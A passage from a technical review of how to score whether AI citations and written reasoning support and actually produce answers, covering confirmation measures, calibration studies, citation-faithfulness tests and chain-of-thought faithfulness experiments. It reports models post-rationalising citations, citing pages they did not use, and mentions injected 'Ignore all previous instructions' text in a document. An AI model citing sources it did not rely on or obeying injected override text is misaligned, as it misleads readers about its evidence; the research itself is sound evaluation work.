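The experiment also compared introducing the extra sentence with "Here is something else you learned" and with "Someone said that". The second wording reduced the average movement in nearly all the set-ups, usually by between 2 and 9 points. Some reduction is reasonable, because hearsay is weaker evidence than fact. But in the three main set-ups the second wording also made models move in the wrong direction more often, which doubt about a speaker doesn't usually justify. For OLMo 2, the rate rose from 16 to 22 percent. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the prompt should present a cited page as true or as something that somebody published, because presenting it as true could make even a blog post about an invented hot-dog championship count as strong evidence.

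To get fewer extreme answers, Jhang asked for five weighted estimates and averaged them. For OLMo 2, this cut the share of extreme answers from 42 to 5 percent, but it also cut the average movement from 20 points to 6. GPT-6.1 Sol's average movement fell by only 2.5 points. Averaging can therefore make every source look weaker, even though it gives more usable priors.

Jhang's labels give only the direction of the change, so they can't show whether the models moved too far or not far enough. Kawada and Kellis judged size against Bayes' rule, which gives the prior log-odds a weight of 1. They showed nine models possible answers to arithmetic problems and measured how much the log-odds afterwards depended on the log-odds before. The models gave the prior log-odds a weight between 0.20 and 0.65. The weight was lower when the answer came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from a user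 (0.30 to 0.85).

A low weight on the prior could distort every measure of support. Suppose a model gives the prior a weight of 0.4, and a page about who invented aspirin adds nothing for or against the claim that aspirin can irritate the stomach. If the prior is 0.95, the prior odds are 19, and 19 to the power of 0.4 is about 3.2. The posterior would fall to 0.76 and LR would be 0.17, so the page would appear to be evidence against the claim. Kawada and Kellis didn't test irrelevant pages, but this effect would fit the drop in confidence that Kim and colleagues found.

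Igoe and colleagues measured weights of evidence directly. Their benchmark has 96,000 hypotheses in biology, such as whether a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a certain kind of cancer cell. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and outputs a probability after each. The change in log-odds is the weight the model gave that result. If the weights are the right size, a result that raises the model's log-odds by 10 decibans should correspond to a tenfold rise in the odds that the hypothesis is true.

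Every model's updates were too large. Igoe and colleagues measure this with a slope, which is 1 when updates are the right size and lower when they are too large. Qwen3 30B without written reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large in decibans. At that slope, a stated likelihood ratio of 20 would justify changing the odds by a factor of only about 1.5. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74, but their probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 0.5 every time.

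Training Qwen3 with rewards for accurate probabilities helped. One of the models Igoe and colleagues trained this way had a slope of 0.89. Another had the best AUROC of all, 0.82, but a slope of only 0.41. So a model can be good at judging how probable a claim is and still misjudge how much one piece of evidence should change that probability.

Both of these studies found that models give new evidence too much weight relative to their prior beliefs, but this may not hold everywhere. According to Jhang, EvolveCast, a study of forecasting questions, concluded that models changed their estimates too little after reading the news.

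### Labels for strengthening and weakening

Evaluators could also skip the probabilities and ask people whether a source makes a claim more or less likely. In *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) built a large dataset of this kind, which is where Jhang's sentences come from. It covers defeasible inferences, which are conclusions that new information can weaken or overturn. In one example, two men and a dog are standing among green hills, and the hypothesis is that the men are farmers. Learning that the dog is a sheepdog strengthens the hypothesis, and learning that the men are studying a tour map weakens it.

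Given the scene, a strengthener is a sentence that makes people think the hypothesis more likely, and a weakener is one that makes them think it less likely. This is incremental support, with the scene as background knowledge. An entailment label would be "neutral" for both the sheepdog and the tour map. But the strengthener and weakener labels record only the direction of the change, on which D, R, LR and Z always agree, so they can't help anyone choose between those four measures.

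Crowd workers wrote about 92,000 of these sentences for photo captions. Other workers then rated them on a five-point scale from "weakens a lot" to "strengthens a lot", and recognised the intended direction for 90 percent of the strengtheners and 77 percent of the weakeners. Writers had to produce one kind or the other, so the dataset has few irrelevant sentences, although citations often point to irrelevant pages. The writers' wording also hints at the label. A classifier given only the new sentence, without the scene or the hypothesis, predicted the label correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for always choosing the more common label.

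A single sentence can strengthen one part of a claim and weaken another. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, split hypotheses into smaller claims and graded the effect on each. In one example, the hypothesis is that a man with a mallet and chisel is trying to finish a sculpture for a church, and the new sentence is that he has just struck the granite for the first time. This counts against his trying to finish, slightly supports the claim that the object is a sculpture, and has no effect on whether it is for a church. Labeling the whole sentence a "weakener" doesn't capture these separate effects.

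Models can now predict these labels well, but their predictions may depend on wording. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) measures a model's consistency, which is how often it gets two paraphrases of the same problem both right or both wrong. A model with 80 percent accuracy scores 1 if it gets all or none of each problem's paraphrases right, and 0.68 if it gets 80 percent of every problem's paraphrases right. None of the models tested had both high accuracy and high consistency.

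A model's judgement of whether a fact strengthens or weakens a hypothesis can also contradict its own conclusion. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) gave models rules about invented objects and then added facts one by one. After each fact, the model said whether the hypothesis held and whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it. When a fact defeated a hypothesis that GPT-5 mini had accepted, the model labelled the fact as weakening 95 percent of the time but gave the correct conclusion only 20 percent of the time. When the question about strengthening came first, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy at recognising weakening facts dropped from 97 to 26 percent. An evaluator who asks a model "does this source support the claim?" may therefore get a different answer from one who asks for two probabilities and compares them.

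### How small errors change the scores

The measures differ in how much they magnify an error in the prior or the posterior. The table shows how a slight error in one input changes the measures for three of the example claims.

| Claim and error | D | R | LR | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor: prior 0.002 instead of 0.001 | 0.019 → 0.018 | 20 → 10 | 20.4 → 10.2 | 0.019 → 0.018 |
| Canberra: posterior 0.99 instead of 0.999 | 0.019 → 0.010 | 1.019 → 1.010 | 20.4 → 2.0 | 0.95 → 0.50 |
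| Museum: posterior 0.85 instead of 0.9 | 0.40 → 0.35 | 1.8 → 1.7 | 9 → 5.7 | 0.8 → 0.7 |

For the mayor's resignation, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the prior halves R and LR but barely changes D and Z. For Canberra, an error of less than one point in the posterior divides LR by ten and nearly halves Z. D also falls by almost half, but it was already very low. An error of five points distorts the museum's LR less than either of the smaller errors distorts the LRs of the other two claims.

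An error in the posterior changes D by the same amount. It changes R by the error divided by P(h), so R is very sensitive to errors when the prior is near 0. When the source supports the claim, it changes Z by the error divided by P(¬h), so Z is very sensitive when the prior is near 1. A small error in either the prior or the posterior changes the natural logarithm of LR by about the error divided by p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that contains the error, so LR is very sensitive when that probability is near 0 or 1.

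Rounding alone can ruin the scores. If a judge answers in multiples of 5 percent, the Canberra claim stays at 100 percent, and both LR and Z are undefined. The ferry claim drops from 100 to 95 percent, which makes LR 0, as if the forum post had proved that the ferry doesn't run every day. Limiting all probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 removes the zeros and infinities, but the Canberra and mayor claims then both get an LR of 2.

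One way to avoid this problem is to ask the model how probable a page like this would be if the claim were true, and how probable if it were false. According to Jhang, a method called LEAP has models judge each piece of evidence this way and then combines the answers with an explicit prior. The ratio of the two likelihoods no longer depends on subtracting numbers near 0 or 1 from each other, though it still doubles if the model says 5 percent instead of 10 for the false case.

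Evaluators can check an LR without knowing the correct probabilities, as long as they know which claims are true. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) starts from Good's idea that a weight of evidence should be as informative about the hypothesis as the evidence itself. If a judge's LRs are correct, an LR of 20 should occur 20 times as often for true claims as for false ones. Other scores, such as an entailment score of 0.9, need a separate calibration step before anyone can read them as weights of evidence. According to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), methods for identifying the author of a disputed text usually produce similarity scores, and none gives reliable LRs without this step.

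### An experiment to compare the measures

Searches of papers from June 2024 onwards found no study that scores citations with D, R, LR or Z and compares the results with human labels. Igoe and colleagues come closest. They compared models' weights of evidence with a relevance ranking set by experts, but their evidence consists of short summaries of experiments. Ding and colleagues used human labels for citations, but tested only similarity scores, entailment classifiers and model judges.

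An experiment could fill this gap, taking some of its items from the dataset in *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (2024), which has 12,681 pairs of statements and citations that people labelled as full, partial or no support. The items should include claims that readers find obvious, uncertain and surprising. For each kind of claim, some pages should state the claim, some should give strong evidence short of proof, some should be irrelevant, and some should give evidence against it.

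Three groups of people would then answer different questions. The first would see only the claims and rate how probable each one is on a scale that allows answers such as "1 in 1,000". The second would see each claim with its page and answer the same question. The third would see two claims, each with its page, and choose the page that better supports its claim. Using separate groups would keep people from adjusting one answer to fit another. The third group would compare pages because that is easier than putting a number on support.

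The first two groups' answers would give D, R, LR and Z for every item, and the third group's choices would show which measure predicts people's judgements best. Pairs like the five examples are the most useful, because the measures disagree about them:

| Measure | Canberra or museum? | Mayor or museum? | Mayor or aspirin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | museum | museum | mayor |
| R | museum | mayor | mayor |
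| LR | Canberra | mayor | mayor |
| Z | Canberra | museum | mayor |
| Posterior | Canberra | museum | aspirin |

Each row is different, so a clear majority on all three kinds of comparison would identify one measure. For example, if people chose Canberra, museum and mayor, the result would favour Z. About 200 independent comparisons of each kind would usually be enough to distinguish a 60 percent preference from an even split. Entailment scores should be tested too. They would score the Canberra, mayor and museum citations equally, so if people split evenly on the first two comparisons and chose the mayor in the third, evaluators could do without priors.

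The evaluator could then recalculate the winning measure using a language model's probabilities instead of the first two groups'. If the measure still predicted people's choices, evaluators could use it without a panel. If it no longer did, the formula would still be right for these readers, and the problem would be the model's probabilities.

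## Whether the model used the source it cites

An evaluator has to experiment on the model to find out whether it relied on the source it cites. Reading the answer and its citation isn't enough, as the Berlin example in the first section illustrated. D, R, LR and Z aren't enough either, because they describe only the claim and the source.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited document was in the model's prompt, supports the statement, and causally affected it. They contrast this with post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from its training and then looks for a document that seems to support the answer. The document may actually support the answer or only share a word with it. For example, a model might answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a page about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

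### Planting words in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Cohere's Command R+, a model trained to cite documents. The model answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. The team then took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. The added phrase gives no information, so they counted a new citation of the altered document as post-rationalisation.

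The model cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when the document was random, 57 percent when it was relevant but the first answer had not cited it, and 55 percent when the first answer had cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer, about two thirds of the total.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a similar test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared each result to a run without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. Planting four words in a previously uncited passage moved the citation in 9 to 15 percent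 of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 3 percent on a set of web questions.

The comparison run without the planted words matters most for documents that the answer already cites elsewhere. Khan and Bhuyan chose such documents and, in one count, included any citation of them. By that count, planting did not raise the citation rate, which was 100 percent without the planted words and 79 to 90 percent with them. It is unclear how far existing citations affect the 55 percent for Command R+, since Wallat and colleagues meant to count only citations for the planted phrase.

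A citation that moves shows that the model chooses citations partly by matching words, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have taken its information about the Joker from the Ledger article both times, in which case its first citation was faithful.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to help. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-7B with such rewards, and found about the same rates. Their test could have detected a change of roughly seven percentage points.

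### Changing the fact on the page

In another test, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a number in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. They concluded that the model had used the passages if its new answer contained the false number, and that it had answered from memory if it repeated the original. By this test, six open models with up to 14 billion parameters gave between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of their answers from memory. The four largest still attached a citation to at least 89 percent of those answers.

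The size of the change affects the result. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6 percent of the time when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3 percent of the time when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model could read the page, reject an implausible date and answer from memory, and the test would count this as not using the page.

It would also be a mistake to assume that a model didn't use a passage because it already knew the answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original answers without any passages, but it followed the false passage in 191 of those cases. The model therefore usually followed the passage when it conflicted with its memory. When the two agree, as they did before the edit, the model may have used either.

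Abbas and colleagues also report that entailment classifiers could not identify which answers came from memory, with an average AUROC of 0.51. They argue that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. But the classifier read the edited passages, which no longer contained the original number, so an accurate one should have rejected every answer from memory. The result is therefore stronger evidence of the classifier's errors than of a limit of entailment. With unedited passages, a perfect classifier would correctly accept a post-rationalised citation whenever the page supports the claim.

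Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked six models to choose the legal principle for which a court had cited a precedent. Replacing the precedent's name with the placeholder "Doe v. Roe" changed the choice in at most 22 percent of cases. The models may have ignored the name, but they could also have worked out the principle from the surrounding text, which stayed the same.

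### Removing a source

An evaluator can also use a leave-one-out test, which deletes one page from the prompt, keeps the wording of the answer fixed, and records how far the answer's probability falls. If it falls a lot, the page was making the answer more likely, given the other pages. A small fall shows only that the model could have produced the answer without that page.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many random combinations of sources instead of one at a time. A source is usually a single sentence, and each has an even chance of staying in the prompt. Let v₁ be 1 if the first source is present and 0 if it is absent, and so on for all d sources. If f(v) is the probability of the original answer with that combination, ContextCite fits the equation

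log [f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_dv_d

The left side is the log-odds of the answer. The weight w₁ estimates how much the first source adds to those log-odds, and serves as that source's score. Lasso fits the weights by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty pushes the weights of unimportant sources to 0. Because few sources usually matter, 32 random removals were enough for a prompt with 98 sentences.

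A high weight means that including the source tends to make the model more likely to write the answer, for good or bad reasons. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions such as "Ignore all previous instructions" in a document, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time.

A low weight can have several causes. If the answer is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so removing the source for the birth year may hardly affect it. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one, for example by making "he" refer to someone else. If the model can state a fact without the page that contains it, that page may also get a low weight.

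Leave-one-out only weakly separated answers that came from the pages from answers that came from memory, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.67 on the answers that Abbas and colleagues had labelled by changing numbers. ContextCite, which they ran on one model, scored 0.51. The best methods averaged 0.79 and compared the model's predictions at the disputed number alone, with and without the passages. Abbas and colleagues conclude that even these methods mostly detect what the model knew rather than what it used.

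### Two pages that say the same thing

Suppose a model has two pages that both give a museum's closing day. The answer has a probability of 0.98 with both pages in the prompt, 0.97 with either one alone, and 0.30 with neither. Removing one page lowers the probability by only 0.01, so leave-one-out suggests that neither page matters, even though removing both lowers it by 0.68.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides this 0.68 between the pages. It adds the pages one at a time in every possible order, credits each page with the rise it causes, and averages over the orders. A page that comes first raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.97, and a page that comes second raises it from 0.97 to 0.98:

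Shapley share = ½ × (0.97 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.98 − 0.97) = 0.34

Each page gets 0.34, for a total of 0.68. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes the same comparison between leave-one-out and Shapley values for a model's internal representations. It notes that if two representations play an identical and critical role but only one is necessary, leave-one-out gives both a value of zero, while their Shapley values are equal and above zero.

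ContextCite would also divide the credit. Fitting its equation to all four combinations, without the penalty, gives each page a weight of 2.37, which multiplies the odds of the answer by about 10.7. But the equation assumes that a page adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, so its predictions are off:

| Pages in the prompt | Actual probability | Predicted by the fitted equation |
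|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Either one | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this problem when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest checking the equation's predictions on combinations not used to fit it.

Shapley shares have a different weakness, which is that they can be the same whether the model needs both pages or only one. Suppose the model instead has the two pages about Lake Arn and Lake Bell, and needs both to say which lake is deeper. The answer has a probability of 0.98 with both pages and 0.30 with one or neither. The first page added now contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.68, so each page's share is again 0.34. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases, because removing one page lowers the probability by 0.68 for the lakes and 0.01 for the museum. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI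 Ecosystems* (2026) gives a related proof that a model in a group can have a Shapley share of one half even when another model makes it completely redundant.

Computing exact Shapley shares also requires the probability for every combination of pages, and 20 pages have over a million combinations. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents.

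Real documents often repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) sampled questions from a benchmark of long documents and found that about a fifth relied on a fact that appeared more than once, often because a sentence repeated a number from a chart. They then tested four models on questions with repeated facts. When they covered only the place the benchmark listed as the source, 76 to 94 percent of previously correct answers stayed correct, compared with 20 to 53 percent when they covered every copy they had found.

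Covering every copy of a fact in the document shows whether the answer depends on the fact being there. Yuan and colleagues point out that this test can't show which copy the model read.

### Influence and support

These tests use the formulas of confirmation theory, but the hypothesis is that the model writes a particular text. A fall in probability is the difference measure D, a fall in log-probability is log R, and ContextCite's weights are in the units of log LR. The exact wording of a long answer always has a tiny probability, so log R and log LR are almost the same for long answers.

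The redundancy problem also arises in confirmation theory. In Christensen's example of deer in a wood, the antler adds little evidence of deer once someone has found the droppings. Leave-one-out includes every other page in the background, k, whereas testing a page alone includes none of them. The Shapley value averages over the possible backgrounds. Someone evaluating support can choose the background to suit the reader, for example by excluding the other pages for a reader who will open only one link.

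Choosing a background doesn't show which page the model used. Suppose the model takes the museum's closing day from page 1 whenever it is present, and uses page 2 only when page 1 is missing. All four probabilities could be the same as before, and page 2 would then get a Shapley share of 0.34 even though the model didn't use it for the answer.

A page's influence on the model can also differ sharply from how well it supports the claim. Suppose a page says that the museum no longer closes on Mondays, but the model overlooks "no longer", and the probability it assigns to "the museum closes on Mondays" rises from 0.2 to 0.9. D is 0.7 and R is 4.5, though the page refutes the claim. Each of the two accurate pages in the redundancy example has a leave-one-out D of only 0.01. These D values correctly describe the model's behaviour, but an evaluator who treated them as measures of support would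 rate the misread page above the accurate ones.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined the two ideas. They used ContextCite to find the sentences that most influenced the model's answer, then asked the model whether those sentences alone showed that the answer was correct. This identified wrong answers better than giving the model the whole context again.

### Inspecting the model's internals

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, June 2026) examines the process inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that determines whether it adds a citation. The model processes text in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each position.

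They ran the model twice on each question, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same structure. They then copied the output of one component from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. To see whether this affected the citation, they compared the model's raw score for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, with its score for a full stop. If L is the bracket's score minus the full stop's, the effect of restoring a component from the relevant run is

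(L after patching − L with the irrelevant document) / (L with the relevant document − L with the irrelevant document)

A value of 0 means that the component made no difference, and 1 means that it fully restored the preference for citing.

Citation depends on many components rather than a single one. The MLP in layer 0 appears to mark "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries this information to the same word in the question. Many components in layers 10 to 20 then contribute. Disrupting one of them, head 8 in layer 15, removed more than 60 percent of the preference for citing, but restoring any single head typically recovered only 10 to 30 percent. Later components, including head 13 in layer 24, raise the bracket's score relative to the full stop's.

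The model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences, so van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may cite by matching names, separately from how it produces the answer. Their comparison can't fully establish this because the irrelevant sentences were about other subjects and so lacked both the name and the answer. A page about Uganda that didn't mention its capital would have tested whether a matching name is enough.

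They also scaled the components' outputs. Multiplying the outputs of components that promote citation by 1.2 restored more than 90 percent of missing citations on simple questions. Multiplying the outputs of the necessary components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On HotpotQA, where answers need several documents, amplification raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1 to 2.4 percent.

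These interventions show that the components affect whether the model cites. They don't make its citations more faithful, because an amplified component could add a citation to an answer the model produced from memory. Van Dort and Heuss tested one model, mainly on prompts with one document, and did not trace how it produces its answers. To establish that a particular citation is faithful, researchers would need to show that information from the cited document reached the answer.

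### Whether readers need faithful citations

If a model says that a museum closes on Mondays and cites a guidebook that confirms it, the reader has the same evidence whether or not the model used the guidebook. People often look up a reference for something they already know, and readers don't usually consider the reference worse for it. Wallat and colleagues say that a faithful model answering from memory should cite itself or omit the citation, but omitting it would deprive the reader of a useful page. Using a source also doesn't make the source reliable, since a model can faithfully repeat a blog post's claim about an invented hot-dog championship.

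The case for faithfulness is stronger when readers can't easily check whether a source supports the answer. Wallat and colleagues give law and medicine as examples, because the documents are complex and a wrong answer can do serious harm. If readers assume from a citation that the model worked from the document, a post-rationalised citation creates unjustified trust. Van Dort and Heuss write that explanations can increase people's trust in an AI system even when they are misleading.

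A reader who never opens the link, though, first needs to know how often such citations support their claims. An evaluator can measure this without knowing how the model chose the citations. Faithfulness matters more when the facts change. If the museum starts closing on Tuesdays and updates its website, a model that relies on the website will give the new closing day, while a model that answers from memory may give the old one and cite the updated page. Testing whether last year's pages supported the models' answers would not have distinguished the two.

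Developers who want to correct errors or credit the publishers whose pages shaped an answer need to know which sources influenced it, as well as which support it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls sources that support an output corroborative and sources that caused it contributive, and argues that many applications need both.

Warning readers about unfaithful citations is still difficult. Abbas and colleagues calculate that a warning is worthwhile only if the share of flags that are correct exceeds 1 / (1 + c), where missing an unfaithful citation does c times as much harm as wrongly flagging a faithful one. If the two errors are equally harmful, more than half of the flags must be correct, but their best detector reached only 45 percent. If a miss is three times as harmful, more than a quarter must be correct, and flagging reduced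 the total harm by 32 percent for one of the six models but by less than 8 percent for each of the others.

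## Whether stated reasoning supports and produces the answer

An evaluator can treat each step of a model's written reasoning as evidence for later steps and the final answer. Like cited evidence, these steps may support the answer well or badly, and the answer may not have depended on them.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, give an example of sound reasoning that the model didn't need. They asked Claude Opus about a man with bladder cancer whose ears began to ring after chemotherapy. The model wrote that hearing damage after chemotherapy points to the drug cisplatin and that cisplatin binds to DNA, then chose the correct option, D. It still chose D when they deleted either step.

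Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give an example of a model using unsound reasoning. In the question, 30 percent of a fictional people own a television and 24 percent of those owners have at least four, so 7.2 percent of the population has at least four. The model answered correctly until the team changed 24 to 20 in one of its reasoning steps. It then calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent, although 7.2 was closer. The altered step was false and the last step didn't follow, but changing the reasoning had changed the answer.

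### Whether each step follows from sound ones

The simplest way to measure support within a reasoning chain is to check whether the earlier steps entail each new one. This check fails when an error spreads to later steps. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. A model miscopies the fraction as 3/5, miscalculates that 5x = 9x − 20, and concludes that x = 5. The conclusion follows from the line before it, but the correct answer is x = 14.

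Their method, ARES, uses a step as a premise only if it has passed the same check. A language model estimates the probability that a set of premises entails a step. Since this estimate is often between 0 and 1, ARES decides at random whether to keep the step:

1. Start with the statements given in the question. Each has a set probability of being sound, usually 1.
2. Estimate the probability that the statements kept so far entail the next step.
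3. Keep the step as a premise with that probability, and otherwise drop it.
4. Continue to the end of the chain, then repeat the whole process many times.
5. Score each step by its average entailment probability over all the runs.

Suppose the question entails step 1 with probability 0.8. Step 2 has an entailment probability of 0.95 if step 1 is among the premises and 0.1 if it isn't. Step 2 then scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78. A checker that accepted every earlier step would give it 0.95.

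The number of runs depends on how precise the scores need to be. For a chain of m steps, all the estimates are within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of runs is at least

ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

For ten steps, a margin of 0.1 and a 90 percent chance of success, this comes to 265 runs. The guarantee covers only the sampling error. If the language model misjudges which statements entail which, more runs will not correct the resulting error.

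You et al. tested ARES on four sets of reasoning chains with labelled errors. The table gives Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model.

| Dataset | ARES | All earlier steps as premises | Judge that reads the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| DeltaBench | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.381 |
| ClaimTrees | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.628 |
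| CaptainCookRecipes | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.530 |

The large gains are on the last two datasets, which You and colleagues built so that errors would spread to later steps. In one ClaimTrees example, a chain uses a rule that doesn't exist to derive the symbol SG, then uses a real rule to get from SG to C6. The checker that accepts all earlier steps gives the second derivation a score of 1, and ARES gives it 0. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES had a Macro-F1 of at least 0.89, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. ARES had little or no advantage over the best alternative on PRMBench and DeltaBench, which contain fewer labelled errors of this kind. With a smaller entailment model, Qwen3-4B, ARES came first only on ClaimTrees.

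An ARES score is a posterior, meaning the probability of a claim given its premises. The ARES paper (You et al.) gives the example of Sarah, who puts on running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk as the sun sets. An entailment model might give a probability of 0.85 that Sarah is going for an evening run. Without the probability of a run before the shoes were mentioned, we can't tell how much they added. A step can also get the maximum score without helping to answer the question. For example, "A week has seven days" follows from any premises but helps answer few questions.

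### How much a step raises the probability of the answer

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, designed a separate score for whether a step helps. They call it information gain:

gain of step i = log P(answer | steps 1 to i) − log P(answer | steps 1 to i − 1)

This is log R, with the step as the evidence, the answer as the claim, and the earlier steps as background. The probabilities come from two trained copies of T5-large, a small language model, and only one copy is given the new step.

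Suppose a model has to say whether a museum is open on 7 December 2026, and it answers "closed". With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the gains could be:

| Step | Probability of "closed" after the step | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | |
| The museum closes on Mondays | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 7 December 2026 is a Monday | 0.96 | 1.16 |
| So the museum is closed that day | 0.99 | 0.03 |

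The gains add up to 1.60, which is log R for the whole chain. Each step's share depends on the order of the steps, because the first two are useful only together. If the model had started with the date, the closing day would probably have had the larger gain.

The third step follows from the first two, so ARES would score it near 1, but it adds almost no information because the answer was already obvious. Prasad and colleagues give a chain the score of its worst step, so a harmless final sentence could make a good chain look uninformative.

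Information gain also doesn't measure whether a step is correct. It is calculated from the model's own answer, right or wrong, so the miscalculated line 5x = 9x − 20 would get a high gain for making "x = 5" more probable. Prasad et al. therefore check correctness separately. An entailment classifier estimates whether the premises stated in a step establish its conclusion, and whether the conclusion contradicts anything earlier. On ClaimTrees, these two checks had a Macro-F1 of only 0.34 and 0.51 with GPT-4o-mini. You et al. attribute this to comparing statements in pairs when a conclusion may need several premises.

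Prasad and colleagues tested the correctness and information gain scores on proofs from a science dataset in which they had planted errors. When their results are converted to AUROC, the correctness score detected invented facts at about 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier metric. Information gain detected irrelevant sentences at about 0.84, compared with 0.77, but was worse than the earlier metrics at detecting sentences repeated word for word. On math solutions written by a model, the best of the new scores correlated at only 0.36 with human ratings of overall quality, up from 0.28. They also reported the best variant of each metric for each type of error, which an evaluator without labels couldn't have identified in advance.

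### Removing the stated reasons

A step with high information gain makes the answer more probable for the scoring model. An evaluator can test whether the answering model depended on its reasons by removing them.

Two widely used scores of this kind come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that mark the words in a text on which they based a decision. The scores are

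comprehensiveness = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text without the marked words)

sufficiency = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | marked words only)

Suppose a model is given a long page, answers that a museum is closed, and marks two sentences as its reasons. The probability of "closed" is 0.96 with the full page, 0.30 without the two sentences, and 0.94 with those sentences alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.96 − 0.30 = 0.66, so the sentences mattered a great deal. Sufficiency is 0.96 − 0.94 = 0.02, and a low score is better despite the name, because it means the rest of the page hardly mattered.

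Both scores measure how much the model's probability for its answer drops when part of the text is removed. Comprehensiveness removes the marked words, and sufficiency removes everything else. Like other removal tests, comprehensiveness falls to nearly zero if the text repeats the same reasons outside the marked words.

The scores are also easy to manipulate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that detects when words have been removed from a text and changes the model's output only then. On a dataset of medical trials, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61 while accuracy on complete texts stayed the same. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65, up from 0.05. The scores can also mislead without manipulation, because a text with words removed is unlike normal input, and a model's confidence may drop for that reason alone.

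### Cutting off or corrupting the reasoning

In ERASER, the reasons are part of the text the model reads. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes the reasons itself, so if an evaluator deletes them, the model still has the question and may be able to answer from that.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, devised the standard tests of whether a model's stated reasoning produces its answer. They used a 175-billion-parameter model, now long out of date, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, called early answering, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. They summarised each test as the area over the curve (AOC), which is 0 if the answer never changes and rises as more answers change.

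| Questions | AOC, early answering | AOC, added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

LogiQA has the second-highest scores although reasoning barely improved accuracy, so a model's answers can depend on reasoning that doesn't help it.

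Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. The model was no more accurate with the dots than with no reasoning, which suggests that the benefit comes from the text of the reasoning and not just from extra computation. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, which is evidence against the specific wording carrying hidden information.

These tests count changed answers, which is a coarse version of the difference measure. If removing a step lowers an answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.60, D is −0.38, but the answer stays the same and the test records no effect.

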